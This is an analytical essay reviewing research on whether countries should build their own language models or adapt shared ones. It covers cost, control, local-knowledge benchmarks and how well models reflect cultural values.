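Sunflower, from the Ugandan organisation Sunbird AI, covers the 40 or so languages spoken in Uganda. Akera, Ouma and colleagues (2025) argue in *Sunflower* that global developers choose languages by number of speakers, available data and likely revenue, and so reach only a few in any one country. A local team can get material that isn't on the web, as Sunbird's did by scanning out-of-print books and transcribing radio programmes. Local team members also speak the languages, so they notice mistakes sooner than a distant company that depends on contractors.

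In 24 of 31 Ugandan languages, the larger Sunflower model, with 32 billion parameters, translated more accurately than the other systems tested. Akera and colleagues also give an example from outside translation, in which someone asked in Acholi how to apply for a passport. ChatGPT took it as a question about the distance between two places, while Sunflower explained which offices to go to. One example proves little about general ability, but it shows that users can miss out on practical information when a model misunderstands their language.

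The comparison does not show that Sunflower's narrow focus caused the improvement. Sunflower had better Ugandan data, and a universal model trained on the same books and broadcasts might have improved just as much. Uganda's languages also belong to several families, so part of what they share is local concepts and vocabulary rather than grammar. And Sunflower is built on Alibaba's Qwen 3, so it already benefits from a shared model trained on many languages.

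Starting from a shared base was probably the right choice. Longpre and colleagues compared finetuning a multilingual model for one language with training a new model from scratch. For models with 2 billion parameters, finetuning was better until training reached between 144 and 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. Larger models need more computing before training from scratch catches up. Few languages have nearly that much text. In the public collections that Chang and colleagues assembled, only 28 of 1,572 languages reached one billion tokens, although larger web collections contain more. The technical evidence therefore supports regional finetuning much more strongly than training separate models from scratch, except for languages with a great deal of text.

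### Who controls the model

A country might want its own model even if it were no better than a shared one. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a guide for governments, describes what a state gives up by relying on a foreign service. The supplier can raise prices, change the model or suspend access without warning. Citizens' data may cross the border and come under foreign law. The supplier also sets the rules for political content, as OpenAI did during the 2024 American election, and its choices affect how the model presents a country's history. Some of the researchers who wrote the guide led the work on two public models, Singapore's SEA-LION and Switzerland's Apertus, so they have a stake in the question, but they don't advise every government to build its own.

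They describe seven routes, which give a government different kinds of control:

| Route | What the government gains | What it still depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Paying a supplier per use | A fast start with almost no hardware | The supplier, for access, rules and data protection |
| Buying a dedicated copy | A stable version, sometimes in a cloud it has approved | The supplier's training and licence |
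| Linking a bought model to its own documents | Local answers from files that stay private | The values trained into the model |
| Partnering with a company | Data and hardware inside its borders | The partner's models |
| Licensing a commercial base and finetuning it | Control of the later training | The supplier's base and licence |
| Adapting open weights | Its own copy, which it can retrain | Original training that it may not be able to inspect |
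| Training from scratch | A say in every stage, including the data | Chips, electricity and scarce experts |

The fear of losing access is a good reason to hold a copy of the weights, but not to train from scratch, because no foreign company can switch off a model that runs on the government's own servers. Using that copy can also keep citizens' data in the country. To change the model's rules, the government also needs some skill in finetuning. It has to train from scratch only if it wants to choose the pretraining data.

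None of these routes guarantees accountability to voters. A national model moves power from a company to a state, and citizens gain only as much influence over the model as they have over the state. Voters can remove an elected government if they dislike how it runs a model. Voters in the UAE, which backs its own model, Falcon, have no such power.

### Why Switzerland and Singapore built their own

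The Apertus team told Lu and colleagues that the immediate trigger for the project was Switzerland's new public supercomputer, Alps, which has 11,000 advanced chips. Researchers wanted to know whether it could train a large model. They also wanted to keep control of an important technology and to show that they could build a model while respecting the rights of people whose data it uses. They published the whole system so that institutions elsewhere could reuse parts of it.

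Apertus, which is Swiss-owned, suggests that a national model need not be limited to its country's own languages. Salamanca and colleagues credit it as the first model family to cover more than 1,000 languages, with about 40% of its pretraining text in languages other than English. They also say it is not the strongest on most tests because its capacity is spread across so many languages. Salamanca and colleagues work for a competitor, but the Apertus team did not aim for first place. It wanted to stay close to the best open models and do especially well in neglected languages, and it says Apertus leads in many of them.

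OpenEuroLLM, an EU-funded consortium of European universities, companies and computing centres, seeks control at the European level. It is developing open models for the EU's official languages, so an Estonian user would depend on a European project rather than an American company, though not on a purely Estonian one.

Singapore developed its SEA-LION models mainly to learn how to train such models, and secondarily because of worries about sending sensitive data to foreign services. The first ones, in 2023, were small and trained from scratch, partly because Meta's original LLaMA licence prohibited commercial use. The project later worked with partners from Thailand and Indonesia to build datasets and train models, and its builders now describe it as shared regional infrastructure.

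### Cost and duplication

The main objection to national models is that they cost a lot and repeat one another's work. OpenAI is right that few countries can build frontier models, but most national projects aim lower, and many states could afford the computing for a model like Apertus. Training the largest Apertus model took about 6 million chip-hours. At about $2 per chip-hour, the rate implied by published costs for two other open models, DeepSeek V3 and Olmo 3.1, that run would have cost around $12 million. Lu and colleagues cite an estimate that all the computing for a model, including experiments, comes to 1.2 to 4 times the final run, so the total might be $14 million to $48 million, before salaries and data.

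Keeping up with commercial suppliers is harder. They replace their models within months to about a year, so a national model soon looks old unless the government pays for another. Lu and colleagues suggest estimating the budget from the market value of a company that has built a comparable model. Cohere, for example, was valued at $7 billion in 2025. That figure includes investors' hopes of future sales, which a public project doesn't need, but it still suggests that a capable team costs far more than one training run.

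Governments can also spend money on systems that are too unreliable to use. New York City spent more than $600,000 to build a legal chatbot that gave unreliable advice, and later shut it down. Even a reliable system does not protect people's data if they use ChatGPT instead.

A Malay speaker can already choose between SEA-LION, Malaysia's own ILMU, the regional model Sailor and Tiny Aya, among others. The teams behind these models probably gather and clean much of the same text. Competition between them may be useful, but for a small language with few skilled engineers, four separate efforts could easily achieve less than a single joint effort.

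Lu and colleagues propose deciding whether to buy or build for each use rather than once for the whole country. A ministry might buy a commercial model for routine drafting, where a leak would matter little, and keep tax records on a system it runs itself. Buying makes sense if suppliers already serve the national language well, while the need to serve minority languages strengthens the case for building. Small early investments, such as a training pilot or a national set of tests, let a government build later without committing to it now. Waiting too long is risky, because experience in training models is slow to acquire. Lu and colleagues don't say how to weigh control against cost, so two governments could follow their framework carefully and reach opposite decisions.

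### National models on foreign foundations

Many builders already combine shared and regional models. From its second version, SEA-LION stopped pretraining from scratch and instead trained open models further, adding Southeast Asian text that it had the legal right to use. The 70-billion-parameter version of SEA-LION v3, based on Meta's Llama, took about 76,000 chip-hours. Meta had used about 6.4 million to train Llama 3 70B, so Singapore's regional training took little more than 1% as much computing. The next version had only 27 billion parameters because users in the region found large models too expensive to run.

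Singapore can keep using the weights it has, whatever Meta does next, but Meta could publish future models on worse terms or not at all. The adapted model also inherits what Meta's model learned about the world from its training data, and finetuning may not change all of it. Even training a model from scratch can depend on foreign hardware. Alps, for example, runs on chips designed by the American company Nvidia.

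Cohere is on both sides of the dispute because it makes the Aya models but also supplies AI to government agencies and sells dedicated copies of its models. BetaKit reports that Canada's government calls it an AI "champion" and uses its services, so for Canada, buying from Cohere can count as supporting a national model. A Korean ministry that bought the same model would be relying on a foreign supplier, just as it would with OpenAI, unless it could run the model itself and keep it after the contract ended.

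## What tests show about local knowledge and values

A Korean ministry needs a model that knows something about Korea, regardless of who owns the model. Many multilingual tests can't measure this because they consist of American exam questions translated into other languages. A model may answer these questions well in Korean and still know little about Korean law or history.

### Exam questions from 86 countries

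In *INCLUDE-2.0*, Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026) describe a test that they built from local sources instead. It has more than 220,000 multiple-choice questions in 91 languages from 86 countries, mostly from school and university exams, professional qualifications and driving tests. The questions are of four kinds:

- Some have the same answer everywhere, such as a problem in mathematics.
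- Some have an answer that depends on the country, such as the voting age.
- Some ask for a widely documented fact about a place, such as its capital.
- Some ask for a fact that appears mainly in local sources, such as the name of a traditional instrument.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 sorted the questions by kind. On a sample of 100, its labels matched human annotators' labels about 80% of the time, so the division between kinds is somewhat imprecise. The table gives the percentage of correct answers in the original languages, averaged over languages. Random guessing would score 25%.

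| Model | Same everywhere | Depends on country | Widely documented | Locally held | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash (Google) | 81.1 | 77.7 | 86.4 | 75.2 | 79.7 |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 78.7 | 76.2 | 86.1 | 72.5 | 77.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 77.0 | 75.9 | 83.3 | 67.0 | 74.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B (Google, open weights) | 70.9 | 66.5 | 80.0 | 57.0 | 67.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B (Meta, open weights) | 56.7 | 55.1 | 65.4 | 45.3 | 54.5 |
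| Aya Expanse 32B (Cohere, open weights) | 50.0 | 48.8 | 57.2 | 38.7 | 48.0 |
| Apertus 70B (Switzerland, open weights) | 41.4 | 39.5 | 45.1 | 32.2 | 38.5 |

All four frontier models in the test, including a smaller OpenAI model, beat every open-weight model. But the frontier models scored 14.5 points lower on locally held facts than on widely documented ones, and the gap was almost the same for the open-weight models. A model can learn what encyclopedias contain about a country and still lack much of what people there learn at school.

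The low scores of Aya Expanse and Apertus say little about whether a country should build its own model. Apertus got only 41.4% right on questions that have nothing to do with any country, so its weakness is mostly general. Size can't be the whole reason, because Meta's Llama of the same size did 16 points better overall. Aya Expanse supports 23 languages, which means that at least 68 of the 91 are languages Cohere did not train it for. And none of the questions come from Switzerland, so Apertus had no chance to show what it knows about its home country. (Romanou and others on the team also worked on Apertus, so a bias against it is unlikely.)

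Gemini 3.5 Flash had the best overall score but came first in only 55 of the 91 languages. Other models won in the remaining 36, but the winner's lead was statistically significant in only 8 of them, which is weak support for choosing a different model in each country. Some of these winners also scored poorly. In Oromo, a language of Ethiopia, Google's small Gemma 3 4B beat Gemini by 27.0% to 23.3%, and both scores are close to guessing.

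Romanou and colleagues also looked for questions about places that 23 models, taken together, answered no better than chance in either the original language or English. These made up 13.6% of the questions about places, but 34.2% of those from Ghana and 30.0% of those from Nigeria. The comparison between countries is rough because their exams differ in subject and difficulty, and the team warns against ranking countries by their scores. Most of the 23 models were fairly weak, so a frontier model may know some of the missing facts. Still, asking in English didn't help, which suggests that better translation would not fill these gaps and that someone would have to supply the facts.

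Frontier models were usually less accurate when a question was translated into English. On questions whose answer involves a particular country, they were 4.3 to 9.7 points more accurate in the original language, while 18 of 20 open-weight models and variants did better in English. Translating questions into English before giving them to an assistant may therefore help users of a weak model but harm users of a strong one. Poor translations could explain part of the difference, since GPT-5.5 produced them and people did not check all of them.

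The test probably overstates how well models do in ordinary use. Multiple choice lets a model eliminate wrong answers, and the instructions included the country each question came from. A person who asks in Spanish about the voting age may not say which of about 20 Spanish-speaking countries they live in.

### Whether models know more about home

A fairer comparison matches models by size. In *MSQA*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) had native speakers write 1,064 questions in 11 languages from local sources, and models had to answer in their own words. In a side experiment on the 84 French questions, CroissantLLM, a French-oriented model with 1.7 billion parameters, got 11 right (13.1%). Alibaba's general multilingual Qwen3 of the same size got 3 right (3.6%). The two models also differ in design and training data, and Chen and colleagues call the result "trend evidence". The result is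 in the direction one would expect, but with so few questions it is weak support for a national policy. A larger general model from the French company Mistral, with 7 billion parameters, got 22.6%.

The main results are scores out of 100, with penalties for wrong answers and, to some extent, for declining to answer. On Chinese questions, a version of Doubao, from the Chinese company ByteDance, scored 55.7 and GPT-5.5 scored 44.5. On Japanese questions, GPT-5.5 led by 48.0 to 27.6. But Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro came first in all 11 languages, including Chinese, where it narrowly beat Doubao with 56.8. Training on local material evidently helps, and a strong enough shared model can make up for having less of it.

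Giving a shared model access to a search engine is an obvious, cheap remedy, and in Chen and colleagues' test it raised the scores of two models by 4 to 5 points but did not help a third model. The researchers found direct evidence in English for only 43 of the 913 non-English questions, so a search tool that favours English pages would often find nothing. A government could do better by connecting the model to its own archives. Users would get little warning of the remaining errors, because most models were right only 20% to 50% of the time even when they reported more than 90% confidence.

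Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *The Masked Advantage*, studied the home advantage in about 80 models and 13 languages. They compared answers to the same local questions in the local language and in English. A model may do worse in Greek simply because its Greek is poor, so they subtracted the same difference on general questions, which need no local knowledge. They measured ability with a standard model from educational testing:

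$$P(\text{correct})=\sigma(\theta-b)$$

Here b is the difficulty of a question, which the team assumed to be the same in every language, and θ is a model's ability on one type of question in one language. The function σ turns the difference into a probability. The "knowledge gap" is then

$$\big(\theta_{\text{local questions, local language}}-\theta_{\text{local questions, English}}\big)-\big(\theta_{\text{general questions, local language}}-\theta_{\text{general questions, English}}\big)$$

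On general questions, models always did better in English. Once the team had subtracted that advantage, the local language gave better access to local knowledge in 98% of the combinations of model and language. The gap was usually larger for models from the region:

| Origin of the models | Language | Gap for home models | Gap for other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| China (6 models) | Chinese | 1.44 | 0.74 |
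| UAE (2 models) | Arabic | 1.25 | 0.65 |
| France (3 models) | French | 1.05 | 0.75 |
| Europe-wide (2 models) | French, Polish, Dutch, Greek | 0.64 | 0.64 |

These figures are in units of ability, not percentage points. The Chinese models' lead of 0.70 is enough to raise a 50% chance of a correct answer to about 67%. The gap compares each model with itself in another language, so a Chinese model could have a large gap because it knows a great deal about China or because it has trouble retrieving those facts in English. The figures therefore don't show that Chinese models know more about China than American ones do. They are also imprecise, because there are only two to six models per region.

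Zhang and colleagues also tested five models, each adapted to one language. All five answered local questions better in that language than in English. But the knowledge gap was larger than in general models only for the two Greek models and the Polish one, and it was slightly smaller for the Persian and Arabic ones. Adaptation seems to improve a model's language more reliably than its access to local knowledge, so a government that finetunes a foreign model should test the two separately.

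### From knowing a norm to reflecting it

A model can describe a norm correctly without giving advice that reflects it. For example, it might correctly report that most people in a country expect children to house their ageing parents, then advise a user there to look for a care home without treating that duty as a reason against it. Chen and colleagues therefore regard local knowledge as necessary but not sufficient for cultural alignment. A model also should not always endorse majority beliefs, and can describe a prejudice accurately without endorsing it.

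Jain and Chopra (2026), in *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture*, tested whether the language of a question changes the advice a model gives. They wrote 20 culturally neutral questions on subjects such as health, business and education. Five models, including two of Cohere's Aya models, answered each question ten times in English, Hindi, Chinese, Swahili, Hebrew and Brazilian Portuguese. They then translated the answers into English and had an AI judge assign each one to a culture. The judge usually chose the culture associated with the answer's original language.

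This is good evidence that language changes the setting a model assumes, but weaker evidence about values. The judge had to pick one of six broad cultures, one of which was just "African", and might have labelled an answer Indian only because it mentioned rupees. A model could discuss Indian banks and weddings but still weigh a family's wishes against a daughter's career exactly as it would for an American.

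The study also compares two models that started from the same Mistral model, Sarvam-m, which an Indian company finetuned for India, and Magistral, from Mistral itself. Sarvam-m gave its better answers in English and Hindi, while Magistral did so in English, Chinese and Portuguese. National finetuning can apparently improve advice in a national language, at least as rated by an AI judge.

A model with distributional pluralism would also have to vary its answers as much as people do. In *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026) took 30 open-ended prompts in each of 13 languages and collected 50 answers to each from 23 open-weight models, including Aya Expanse. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, two answers from the same model averaged 0.857, answers from two different models 0.750, and answers from two people 0.657. Answers from different models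 were more alike than answers from different people in every language except Basque. The better a model was at a language, the more similar its answers in that language were to one another, relative to the similarity among people's answers.

Several national models might therefore add less variety than their number suggests, especially if their builders start from the same few base models. However, similar wording doesn't necessarily mean similar values. The prompts also differed between languages, so the experiment can't show whether a model gives the same advice in Polish as in Chinese.

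*XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models point out local sensitivities that the user doesn't ask about. It has 100 scenarios for each of ten countries. In Türkiye, for example, a user asks for help with a larger task and mentions in passing a plan to throw away bread, which many people there find disrespectful. Ten large general models pointed out such problems 49.9% of the time on average, ranging from 11.5% for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick to 76.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The average was 83.2% when the researchers raised the same sensitivities in short, direct questions, so models often fail to point out a taboo within a larger task even when they can identify it in a direct question.

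The 27 local models did far worse. Most pointed out fewer than 15% of the problems, and several pointed out none. Many of them are small, but even some large ones did badly, so training on a country's language is not enough. But a local focus cannot be the only cause of the low scores, because Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, both large general models, also scored below 15%. The test also favours global models. An OpenAI model searched the web to suggest sensitivities, and native speakers chose among its suggestions, so taboos that outsiders seldom write about had little chance of being included.

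### Comparing models with people's answers

The most direct way to measure a model's values is to ask it questions that people have already answered. Researchers mostly take these questions from the World Values Survey. The survey's latest wave covers 66 countries and regions, with more than 1,000 respondents in each country, according to *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025). *Calibrated to Whom?* (2026) reviews earlier studies, which repeatedly found that models answer like people in the United States or other Western countries, even when the question is in another language. Exceptions include a study in which GPT-4's answers matched Chinese values better than American or Arab ones.

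Together with Jain and Chopra's experiment, this suggests that switching to Hindi changes the setting of an answer more easily than its values. But survey answers from models are weak evidence. According to *Calibrated to Whom?*, a model that has to pick an option may answer differently than it would freely, and small changes in wording can alter its choice. Scores on one popular questionnaire also include a constant that each researcher sets, so a model's scores can move closer to Japan's or Sweden's even if its answers stay the same.

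The surveys have limits too. *Aligned but Flattened* (2026) acknowledges that its World Values Survey data date from 2017 to 2021, and opinions may have changed since. *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (2025) notes that the survey captures a country's mainstream views, not all of them, so a model that matched the national average could still misrepresent a religious minority. The choice of survey seems to matter less. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) tested whether models simulate people from some countries better than people from others, and found the same main inequalities with a second international survey.

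Researchers often tell a model to answer as someone from a given country would. If it then predicts Egyptians' answers well, it has some information about Egyptians' values, but its answers may not reflect those values when the prompt doesn't mention Egypt.

Language is a poor substitute for country in predicting a user's values. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) uses survey data from Egypt, Jordan and Morocco for Arabic; Argentina, Colombia and Mexico for Spanish; and Britain, Kenya and the United States for English. A model that inferred values from language alone would treat an English-speaking user in Nairobi like one in London. A Kenyan model would avoid that mistake, but a shared model that knew the user's location might avoid it too.

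That study tests four general models, three American and one Chinese, on 101 survey questions. No study so far seems to have given a national model and a shared one the same questions and compared both with the answers of the country's own people. A fair comparison would need two models of the same size and origin, such as Singapore's SEA-LION and the version of Llama it was built from. It would have to tell the shared model which country the user lives in, since any government adapting it would do at least that. It would also have to ask for advice as well as survey answers, because a model can correctly predict what Singaporeans think about caring for parents but still give a Singaporean advice that doesn't take those views into account.
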